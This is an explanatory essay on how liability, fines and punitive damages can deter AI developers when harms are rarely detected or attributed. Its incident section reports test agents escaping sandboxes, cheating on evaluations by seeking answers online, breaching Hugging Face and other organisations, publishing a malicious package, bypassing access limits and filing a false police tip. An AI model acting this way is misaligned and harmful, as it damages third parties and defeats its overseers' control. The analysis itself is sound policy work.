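# Deterring AI developers when harms are rarely detected and hard to attribute

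## How liability deters, and where AI harms escape it

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others. Courts impose it to compensate victims. Economists who study law stress a second purpose, which is to deter harm. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. But if few of its harms are detected, or nobody can show who caused them, the company can expect to pay for few of them, so even very large awards will have little effect on how much it spends on safety.

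Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in this position for many of the harms their systems can cause. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their products reach a very large number of people. Increasingly, the models also work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps and using websites and other software much as a person would. An outsider who finds the results often can't tell which company's system produced them. The law that applies to these companies is mostly ordinary accident law and consumer protection law, which developed around visible injuries.

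### Why a company that must pay takes care

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a service that has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $2 million a year would cut the chance to 5% and the expected harm to $5 million. The monitoring is worth having because it prevents $5 million of expected harm for $2 million. A developer that always pays for the harm will buy it, because its expected yearly costs fall from $10 million to $7 million, but for a developer that never pays, monitoring only adds $2 million a year in costs.

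Most real cases fall in between. Let p be the *chance of paying*, the probability that a developer that causes a harm ends up paying for it. The *expected penalty* is p times the amount paid. The monitoring now saves the developer p × $5 million a year, which exceeds the $2 million cost only if p is above 0.4. At p = 0.05, the saving is $250,000, an eighth of the cost, so a developer whose only reason to monitor was to avoid penalties would skip it.

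The general version takes a little algebra. Let x be spending on care, r(x) the probability of harm at that level of spending, and H the size of the harm. The total cost to everyone is x + r(x)H, which is lowest at the point where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The developer minimises x + p·r(x)H instead, and it stops spending at the point where one more dollar prevents 1/p dollars of expected harm. With p = 0.05 that is $20. A precaution that would prevent $15 of harm for every dollar spent is an excellent bargain for the public, and this developer will not take it. (The textbook correction is to multiply damages by the same 1/p.)

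The model assumes that the company knows its chance of paying, cares only about cost and can afford any damages a court orders. None of this is quite true of real firms. Managers may want to avoid hurting people for its own sake, and customers or investors may leave a company whose product hurts people. These pressures add to the threat of liability, although most of them also depend on somebody discovering the harm.

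### Negligence, strict liability and the main sanctions

Courts use two rules to decide whether a company owes anything. Under *negligence*, it pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, the developer in the example is negligent if it doesn't use monitoring, but owes nothing if it does and the harm happens anyway.

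Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, the journalist Kahn (2026) gives the example of a tiger owner, who in many jurisdictions is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Strict liability also gives a careful company a reason to consider how widely to release a risky system, because the company still pays for any harm its precautions don't prevent. Under negligence, a company has no such reason once its precautions are adequate.

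The two rules also differ in how likely the developer must be to pay before it buys the monitoring. Under strict liability, the developer in the example buys it if p is above 0.4. Under negligence the threshold can fall to 0.2, because monitoring frees the developer from the whole expected bill of p × $10 million, whereas under strict liability monitoring only halves that bill. But the threshold goes back up to 0.4 if courts charge a careless developer only for the harm that proper monitoring would have prevented. p is also likely to be lower under negligence, because the victim must prove carelessness, which for an AI system means reconstructing what the developer knew and what it could have done. At p = 0.05 the developer skips the monitoring under either rule.

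If the company is liable or has broken a regulation, it may face several kinds of sanction. *Compensatory damages* cover the victim's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings or the cost of rebuilding a computer system. *Punitive damages* are awarded to the victim on top of those losses to punish and deter; American courts reserve them for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. A *civil fine* or civil penalty goes to the state, which can often collect it without showing that anyone suffered a loss. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to add a safeguard or withdraw a product.

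### Four steps between a harm and a payment

A developer pays for a harm only if people notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and trace the system to that developer. The victim or a public authority must then prove the case and collect the money. Any of these steps can fail. Lawyers and economists call the second and third steps *attribution*, which means showing that a particular AI system, and so a particular developer, caused the harm.

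Suppose that people notice half of all harms, recognise AI as the cause in 40% of the cases they notice, trace the developer in half of the cases they recognise, and prove and collect in half of the cases they trace. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Of 1,000 harms, 500 come to notice, 200 of them look like the work of an AI system, 100 lead to a developer and 50 end in payment. The chance of paying is

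0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

If each harm costs its victim $1 million, the developer has caused $1 billion of damage and pays $50 million. Its expected penalty for each $1 million harm is $50,000.

The result is low because the four figures are multiplied together, though none looks disastrous by itself. Even with a 90% success rate at every step, p would be only about 0.66. Multiplication also limits how much any reform of a single step can raise p. Perfect tracing would raise it in the example only from 0.05 to 0.10. A presumption of causation, which would make the developer disprove its role, helps only a victim who already knows of the harm and suspects an AI system. Damage to the developer's reputation requires only the first three steps, because customers can leave without waiting for a verdict. On the same figures, one harm in ten would reach that point.

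Which step fails depends on the kind of harm. A diffuse harm spreads a large loss thinly over many people. For example, an AI loan-pricing tool that overcharged five million borrowers by $20 each a year would take $100 million a year from them in total. No borrower would have reason to compare their offer with the one a better tool would have made, so the harm would go unnoticed. A borrower who did notice would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over $20, so the last step may fail too unless a court lets borrowers sue as a group.

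People notice a delayed harm but not its origin. An AI coding assistant might write a subtle security flaw into a hospital's software in 2026, and a thief might use the flaw to steal patient records in 2030. The hospital will notice the theft, but it is much less likely to recognise that an AI system wrote the faulty lines, after several programmers have edited them and the assistant's logs are gone. The deadline for suing may also have passed.

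A harm is untraceable when AI clearly caused it but no one can identify the model's developer. For example, a fraudster might clone a woman's voice and phone her father to ask for money. The father soon learns that the voice was artificial, but dozens of models could have produced it. If the fraudster used a model whose weights anyone can download and run on a private computer, no AI company has a record of the call, and the father's case stops at the third step.

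These categories overlap, since a harm can be both diffuse and delayed. They describe what a victim can see. The events of 2026 give reason to doubt that the developer sees much more, even with its engineers and logs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic missed in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking online for answers to tasks they were stuck on.

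According to the technical report that OpenAI published with that account, agents reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, eleven days after the agents got out and eight days after the break-in began. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21. By then the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and seen some internal data. They had also taken control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, with passwords or keys they found exposed on the internet.

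OpenAI had earlier chances to act, but it failed to bring what its staff knew to the people who could have acted on it. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal software server as an improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity knocked the server out on July 4. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, one day before the agents got out again. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the message board mattered, although another part of the company had seen it in use.

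The victim, Hugging Face, did better at the first two steps. It detected the intrusion, stopped it and recognised it as the work of an AI agent, all without OpenAI's help. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face wrote in its July 16 notice, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model behind the attack was "still not known". OpenAI came forward only five days later, so Hugging Face might have identified the model itself given more time. Few victims will have its expertise, though, and a hospital or a small shop would probably have concluded only that hackers were responsible.

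OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three cases in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. In each case the instructions said Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. In one case Claude obtained several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another it published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a scanner at a security company whose credentials Claude then used. In the third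 case Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and then broke into a company's web application.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Until Anthropic contacted them, they had no chance of making it pay, however strong their legal claims might have been.

The first search also missed a fourth intrusion, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

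Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes a last group of incidents. Claude took four kinds of action on real websites and servers during tests and internal work: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and notified each agency.

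*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that on July 18 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of the incident from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Other incidents included half-completed visa applications on a State Department site. Kahn noted that Anthropic had apparently discovered these incidents only recently, while combing through old logs. The White House responded by ordering the leading developers to disclose any such incidents at once.

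These cases can't be used to estimate what share of all harms stays hidden, because they include only harms that were discovered. Most of them did little damage, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is some evidence that its own records don't contain many worse intrusions. But discovery was slow even though the conditions favoured it. The models were running in the developers' own tests, the developers stored a transcript of what each model did, and most of the victims were identifiable organisations. Discovery still took between eleven days and seven months, and Anthropic started its review only because another company had made an embarrassing disclosure.

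Once it started looking, Anthropic took about a day to find three intrusions and identify the models responsible. Tracing harms of this type therefore depends less on technology than on whether the developer keeps logs, searches them and tells the victim. A developer that did none of this would reduce its own chance of paying damages.

### What a developer faces today

Private lawsuits are the most common legal threat. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) counted dozens of them against OpenAI alone by mid-October 2026. Governments have also begun to sue. Florida became the first American state to do so in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September.

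On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises the claims. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about these risks. They seek civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, and some also want limits on developing self-improving models. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users, such as parental controls and break reminders, and would work with the states on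 rules for the whole industry.

The choice to sue under consumer protection law affects how likely a company is to pay. A family that sues over a death must show that the chatbot caused it. An attorney general who seeks civil penalties for deception can generally succeed by showing that the company misled the public about its product, without proving how any one user was harmed. This avoids much of the attribution problem. It can also bring in large sums. Newsroom America reported that the same approach had won $942 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The campaign against OpenAI is much smaller than the one against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined in 2023. A deception claim also covers only what a company told the public, so it does little about harms on which the company made no promises. Nor does it do much about harms the attorney general has never heard of.

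Newer statutes add AI-specific fines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act is broader. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and prohibits certain uses of AI.

| Law | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
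|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2, 2025; the European Commission has had the power to fine since August 2, 2026 |
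| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Prohibitions in force since February 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2025 |

The maximum American fines are small for the companies concerned. Both state laws fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. Even if a fine of that size were certain, it would not persuade the developer in the earlier example to spend $2 million on monitoring, unless the state could count several violations. The European fines are much larger. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million.

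Both state laws impose fines for breaching duties such as publishing a safety plan, following it and reporting incidents. A developer that met all these duties and still caused great harm would owe nothing under either law, and neither law gives an injured person a right to sue for the injury. Injured people would have to seek compensation in the ordinary courts, where the four steps apply in full.

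Some harms do pass through those steps. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Cases like these reach court because the early steps are easy. The death is unmistakable, the conversations survive on the teenager's phone or account, and the app carries the name of the company that made it. The loss is also grave enough for lawyers to take the case. The dispute is over the last step, chiefly whether the death would have happened without the chatbot. Even a family that wins may not collect, since a company can run out of money. Kahn listed a bankruptcy filing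 by Character.AI among the news of mid-October 2026.

Developers do seem to respond when the chance of paying is high. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the California suit, and in August 2026 it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits. Bad publicity and pressure from legislators also encouraged these changes, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. But this response depends on how visible a harm is, which is separate from how large it is. Suppose one harm in ten is as visible as a death and has a 0.5 chance of leading to payment, while the other nine have no chance. The average is still 0.05. The developer in the first example would buy monitoring for the visible hazards, because 0.5 is above its threshold of 0.4, and would spend nothing on the rest.

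## How large a penalty must be when most harms go unpunished

A developer that pays for only one in twenty of the harms it causes will take as much care as one that always pays, provided it pays twenty times the damage when it does pay. This multiple is called the *damage multiplier*. In the simplest model it equals 1/p, where p is the probability that the developer has to pay for a given harm.

### Deriving the multiplier

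As before, a developer that spends x on care has a probability r(x) of causing a harm of size H, and p is its chance of paying. Let D be the amount the developer pays when it does pay. Under strict liability, its expected cost is x + p·r(x)D, while the total cost to everyone is x + r(x)H. These two expressions are identical when pD = H, and then the level of care that is cheapest for the developer is also cheapest for society. Dividing by p gives

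D = H/p.

This holds whatever the shape of r(x), so a court that uses the formula needs to know only H and p, not which precautions were available or what they would have cost.

For a harm of $100 million and a 5% chance of being penalized (p = 0.05), the penalty D is $2 billion. The expected penalty for each harm is then 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, which equals the damage done. The developer skipped the $2 million monitoring system when damages were purely compensatory, but now buys it because it saves the developer $5 million a year.

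Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds an early version of this idea in Cesare Beccaria's work on crime from the 1760s and a more explicit one in Jeremy Bentham. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, quotes Bentham's rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker built a mathematical theory of law enforcement on this relation between certainty and severity. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied the theory to civil awards and argued that courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) would add them even where the defendant did nothing outrageous and had escaped earlier claims by luck. American law is far from this position. Under the Supreme Court's constitutional rulings, punitive damages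 rarely survive at ten or more times the compensatory award, whereas the theory requires nineteen times when p = 0.05.

Enforcement costs raise the fine slightly. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show that the fine should also cover these costs, each divided by the chance of payment when the state incurs it. If investigation and trial cost $10 million and start only after someone has traced the developer, when the chance of payment is already 0.5, they add $20 million to the fine. Collecting the fine might add another $1 million. The total is then $2.021 billion, so these costs have little effect compared with the multiplier.

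Losing customers reduces the damages needed for deterrence. Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, notes that damage to a company's reputation can raise its costs above the harm it did. If one harm in ten becomes public and each of those costs the developer $200 million in lost business, the expected loss is $20 million per harm. Expected damages need to supply only the other $80 million, so D falls to $1.6 billion.

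### Late payment

The formula assumes that the developer pays as soon as the harm happens. Litigation can take years, and a company would rather owe money later than now because it can use the money in the meantime. Suppose the developer pays eight years after the harm, owes no interest, and discounts at 15% a year, which means that it regards $1.15 due in a year as equivalent to $1 today. At the time of the harm, the payment is worth only D/1.15⁸ to it, about a third of D. For the expected penalty to equal H, the award must be

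D = H × 1.15⁸/p = $100 million × 3.06/0.05 ≈ $6.1 billion.

If a court overlooked the delay and awarded $2 billion, the expected penalty would be about $33 million. Monitoring would then save the developer about $1.6 million a year, which is less than it costs.

Interest on the award reduces the adjustment needed. With interest at 5% a year, the necessary award before interest is about $4.1 billion. At 15%, interest matches the discount rate and no adjustment is needed. A 15% discount rate is plausible for a young company whose investors expect high returns. Executives who expect to leave within eight years may give the payment even less weight than that rate implies.

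### When the court or the developer misjudges p

If a court believes p is 0.10 when the developer actually pays for only 5% of its harms, it will multiply the $100 million in damages by ten and award $1 billion. The developer's expected penalty is then $50 million, half of what it should be. It will still buy the $2 million monitoring system, which saves it $2.5 million a year. But it would refuse an equally effective system that cost $3 million, even though that system would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

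If the court instead underestimates p as 0.025, it awards $4 billion, and the developer would spend up to $10 million a year to prevent the same $5 million of harm. The expected penalty is H times the true p divided by the court's estimate, so small errors matter most when p is small. Estimating 2% when p is 1% halves the expected penalty, while estimating 51% when p is 50% reduces it by about 2%.

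Courts have little evidence for estimating p because they see only the harms that reach them. They also have to estimate the chance of paying that the developer faced when it chose its precautions, before anyone had caught it. The best evidence is probably in developers' logs. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached after its July search had noticed the intrusion. Two cases are far too few for an estimate, but a regulator with access to every developer's logs could count unnoticed harms on a larger scale.

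Even a court that knew p exactly could set the wrong penalty, because the developer's behaviour depends, as Craswell points out, on what the developer believes p to be. If it believes it will pay for one harm in a hundred, it expects a $2 billion award to cost it $20 million per harm.

### A $1 million fine and a $1 billion incident

The catastrophes that California's SB 53 aims to prevent include single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the probability of punishment, p, is 0.05, a $1 billion harm requires a payment of $20 billion, which is 20,000 times the law's $1 million cap on fines. The expected value of one maximum fine is $50,000.

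This comparison is a little unfair, because SB 53 fines developers for breaches of duty whether or not they cause harm. A fine for a dangerous act can be much smaller than a fine for the resulting harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million spill. If enforcement is certain, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a spill, and the owner is more likely to be able to afford it.

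By the same reasoning, a $1 million fine is enough for a breach that raises the chance of a $1 billion incident by no more than 0.1 percentage points, if the state always catches the breach. The state will probably catch a developer that fails to publish a safety plan, but one that publishes a plan and quietly ignores it is harder to catch. If the state finds one such breach in twenty, the $1 million cap is enough only for breaches that raise the chance by 0.005 percentage points or less.

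### Becker's case for rare, very large penalties

A government can change the probability of punishment, p, for instance by hiring more investigators. Becker asked what combination of p and penalty it should choose. Investigators cost money, while a fine moves money from the offender to the state. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can halve p, double the fine and prevent just as many offences at lower cost. It can repeat this until p is close to zero and the fine is enormous. For example, a $10 billion penalty imposed for one harm in a hundred would deter as well as a $2 billion penalty imposed for one in twenty.

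Real enforcement follows this plan in catching few offenders, but not in imposing high penalties on those it catches. Polinsky and Shavell report that the chance of arrest for drunk driving in the United States was about 0.3%, and that tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995. But the usual penalty for underpaying tax was only 20% of the shortfall, so a taxpayer who withheld a dollar could expect to pay back about two cents on average. They also cite an estimate that corporate fines averaged 33% of the harm, though this excludes restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. They conclude that many fines could rise considerably. However, taking the plan to its limit would fail for several reasons.

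A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer has $1 billion in assets, its expected penalty can't exceed $50 million when the probability of being penalized is p = 0.05, or $10 million when p = 0.01, however large the award.

A risk-averse company considers a 1% chance of losing $10 billion worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Even a careful developer faces this kind of gamble under strict liability, because no precaution removes every risk, and it may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. Diamond, whose research Exxon funded, argues that such overdeterrence does more harm when an activity has benefits that the company doesn't capture, and gives innovation as an example. At least some AI products have such benefits.

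Some offenders may respond less to rare penalties than the theory predicts. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in which raising the chance of conviction usually reduced offending more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. If AI developers respond the same way, making penalties larger but less likely would weaken deterrence even if the expected penalty stayed the same. But companies with lawyers and finance departments may respond differently from individual criminals.

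Very large penalties also remove the incentive to keep a bad situation from getting worse. The correct payment for a $100 million harm already takes all the assets of a developer with $2 billion. If its agent has done that much damage to one company and is moving on to ten others, the developer has nothing more to lose in damages, so liability gives it no reason to stop the agent quickly. Economists call this incentive *marginal deterrence*. To preserve it, penalties must rise with the harm, which they can't do if moderate harms already carry the maximum.

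Courts sometimes blame the wrong defendant, a real danger when dozens of models can clone the same voice. Suppose a developer that causes a $100 million harm has a 5% chance of paying for it, while one that prevents the harm still has a 1% chance of paying for a similar one because a rival's model produces much the same output. Prevention then lowers the chance of paying by only four percentage points, and the necessary award rises to $100 million/0.04 = $2.5 billion. The innocent developer's expected bill is $25 million, compared with $1 million under purely compensatory damages.

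Becker recognised that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Severe penalties also give a company more reason to hide what happened. Either response lowers p, the probability of punishment, which offsets part of the increase in the penalty.

### When p depends on the developer's precautions

The 1/p rule also assumes that p stays the same whatever the developer does. Craswell shows why this matters with the example of a firm that has a 1% chance of leaking toxic waste. A leak would cause $6 million in damage, or $5 million if the firm alters its operations, so the alteration reduces expected damage by $10,000 (1% of $1 million). If the firm changes nothing, it has a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak. Altering its operations might lower that chance, for instance because prosecutors are more lenient towards a firm that has made an effort.

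| Chance of paying after the improvement | Expected savings from the improvement, with no multiplier | Best single multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

Where the improvement lowers p, the firm pays less after a leak and is also less likely to pay at all. A single multiplier of four would magnify both gains and deter too much. A court could still use 1/p if it recalculated the multiplier for each defendant, but with the figures in the third row it would charge the improved firm $50 million and the careless firm $24 million, which few juries would accept. The ordinary multiplier of four becomes correct again if courts reliably charge a firm only for the extra harm its carelessness caused.

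For AI developers, precautions may instead raise p. Monitoring an AI system creates records that help victims and regulators trace a harm to the developer. Suppose the $2 million monitoring system doubles p from 0.05 to 0.10 while halving the yearly chance of harm from 10% to 5%. The developer's yearly chance of having to pay is 0.5% both without monitoring (10% × 0.05) and with it (5% × 0.10). Under strict liability, the system therefore does not reduce the developer's expected payments, so no single multiplier, however large, gives the developer a reason to buy it.

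Separate multipliers solve this problem. A court could charge the unmonitored developer twenty times the harm and the monitored one ten times. The expected yearly bill would fall from $10 million to $5 million if the developer installed monitoring. This approach is also easier to defend to a jury than Craswell's, because a developer that kept proper records pays less for the same harm.

### When p depends on the award

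Larger awards also attract more lawsuits. Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, describe a group of victims of whom only one in ten sues. Under the 1/p rule, damages would be multiplied by ten. But if tenfold damages lead all of them to sue, the injurer pays ten times the total harm.

The multiplier that makes injurers bear the full cost of their conduct can differ from the one that minimizes total costs, including legal costs. Suppose an injury costs the victim $100, and $20 of care lowers its probability from 75% to 25%. Care then saves a net $30. But a lawsuit costs each side $61, and careful injurers still cause an injury a quarter of the time, so the expected cost of litigation is $30.50. Society would be 50 cents better off if nobody sued. Full deterrence requires a multiplier of 1.38, but total costs are lowest with a multiplier below 0.61, because victims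 would then recover less than they would spend on suing.

Hylton and Miceli use data on American litigation to make a preliminary estimate that full deterrence requires a damages multiplier of about two for accident and injury claims as a whole. AI harms probably require a larger one. Car accidents make up half of the claims, and the model assumes that victims know who injured them and fail to sue only because suing is expensive. A higher award doesn't help a victim who doesn't know that an AI system was involved, and it may not help one who does. For example, multiplying a borrower's $20 overcharge by twenty gives $400, which is still too little to interest most lawyers unless many borrowers can sue together.

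A successful lawsuit can also alert other victims that they were harmed. *Publicity and the Optimal Punitive Damage Multiplier* (Yun 2001) models a company that has harmed ten people. Each has a 10% chance of detecting the harm and then a 50% chance of winning in court, so the chance that a given victim wins, p, is 0.05. If each win has a 50% chance of attracting publicity that raises the other victims' chance of detection to 40%, the right total award falls from 20 times the harm to 15.2 times. The reduction is larger when there are more victims. This is relevant to chatbots because one product can harm many users in similar ways, and a well-publicised case may lead other families to look through old conversations.

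### Penalties based on the developer's gain

Some harms, such as a chatbot revealing thousands of private conversations, can't be reliably valued in money. A court or regulator that can't measure H can start from the developer's gain instead, and set the penalty high enough that carelessness isn't profitable.

In the running example, the developer gains $2 million a year by not monitoring. Suppose the law requires monitoring and excuses developers that monitor from paying for harms. A developer that doesn't monitor has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a harm and paying for it, so complying is cheaper if the payment exceeds $2 million/0.005 = $400 million. If a regulator can fine developers for not monitoring, even when no harm has occurred, and catches one in twenty violators each year, a fine above $40 million is enough.

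Both figures are far below $2 billion because compliance removes the entire threat of a penalty. They are also minimums. Craswell explains that if a company can be certain of escaping liability by meeting a clear standard, a penalty well above the minimum does not overdeter. An error in estimating p is then much less serious, as long as the regulator errs toward a higher penalty.

Before a penalty can remove what a developer gained by skipping a precaution, someone must decide which precautions the law requires. A penalty of H/p, the harm divided by the probability of punishment, avoids that question. A gain-based penalty would also enforce a required precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 article mentions removing gains only for malicious acts, where society has no reason to count the offender's gain as a benefit. The gain can also be hard to measure.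 A developer that skips a month of safety testing saves the testers' wages, but it may also release its model a month before a rival does, which could be worth far more.

### One multiplier for visible and hidden harms

Some of the assumptions behind H/p are reasonable for AI developers. Developers are businesses that compare costs, and some of the losses they cause, such as the cost of rebuilding a hacked server, are easy to measure. Their ability to pay varies a great deal. A company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would need about four years' revenue to pay $2 billion.

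The most serious problem is the assumption that one value of p describes all of a developer's harms. In the earlier example of ten harms, only the visible one could lead to payment, and the chance that it would was 0.5, so the average across all ten was 0.05. A court using this average would multiply damages by twenty. If each harm is $100 million, the expected payment for the visible one would be 0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion, which equals the damage from all ten.

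This penalty gives the developer the right incentive to take precautions that reduce every kind of harm in the same proportion, such as training the underlying model more carefully, but the wrong incentive for more specific precautions. The developer would spend up to $10 to prevent $1 of visible harm and nothing to prevent hidden harm, so it might keep adding safeguards for teenage users and never check its coding assistant for security flaws. A multiplier of two would be correct for the visible harm, but no multiplier works for the nine hidden harms, because the developer never pays for them.

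## Punitive damages against AI developers

Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, could in principle provide the multiplier required by the 1/p rule. But American courts use them mainly to punish outrageous behaviour, and the rules for awarding them exclude most cases where a multiplier would be useful.

### Proof of malice or recklessness

A plaintiff who wants punitive damages usually has to prove malice or recklessness. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a standard formulation that requires the defendant to have acted from an "evil motive" or with "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A company is reckless when it knows of a substantial risk and disregards it.

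Neither condition is closely related to the chance of escaping payment. A company that recklessly causes a conspicuous accident may face punitive damages even though p is close to one and compensatory damages would deter it well enough. But a merely careless company pays only compensation, even if most of the harm it causes is never traced. This includes a developer that skips monitoring because its engineers carelessly but honestly believe the system is safe.

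Plaintiffs therefore need evidence of what the company knew. Ramakrishnan describes several complaints over suicides which allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model a day before Google released a rival. They also allege that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. In one of these cases, OpenAI has responded that it tested the model thoroughly.

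Punitive damages that depend on what a developer knew can discourage it from looking for dangers. A developer that tests a model and records the dangers creates evidence that it knew about them, and Ramakrishnan argues that fear of punitive damages gives developers another reason not to test or disclose. But the same records can help a developer show that it took reasonable care, so liability may also encourage testing.

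### Limits on the amount

The US Constitution also limits the punitive damages a reckless defendant has to pay. Curtis Campbell and his wife won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages from the insurer State Farm, which had refused to settle claims against him after a car accident. In *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary treatment by the state. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that four to one might already be close to the limit. Where the compensatory award was large, the limit might be one to one.

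Utah's highest court defended the $145 million punitive award partly on the ground that State Farm would face punishment in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Under the 1/p rule, that figure would justify a payment of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

The table applies several ratios to the running example, a $100 million harm with p = 0.05, and assumes that the jury finds the developer reckless.

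| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensatory damages | Total payment | Expected penalty per harm | Yearly saving from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $5 million | $0.25 million |
| 1 | $200 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| 4 | $500 million | $25 million | $1.25 million |
| 9 | $1 billion | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 19 | $2 billion | $100 million | $5 million |

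Monitoring costs $2 million a year, so the developer would buy it at only two of these ratios, nine and nineteen. But for a loss as large as $100 million, the Court's guidance suggests a ratio of one.

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, or when an especially bad act causes only a small economic loss. It repeated this in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). This exception could help victims of hidden harms, such as borrowers whom an AI tool secretly overcharged by $20 each.

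*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also makes it harder to use punitive damages to make up for victims who never sue. The widow of an Oregon smoker had won $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider injuries to people outside the case when judging how reprehensible a company's conduct was, but may not use punitive damages to punish the company for those injuries. A jury that multiplied damages by twenty because nineteen other victims had never sued would come very close to doing what the Court forbade.

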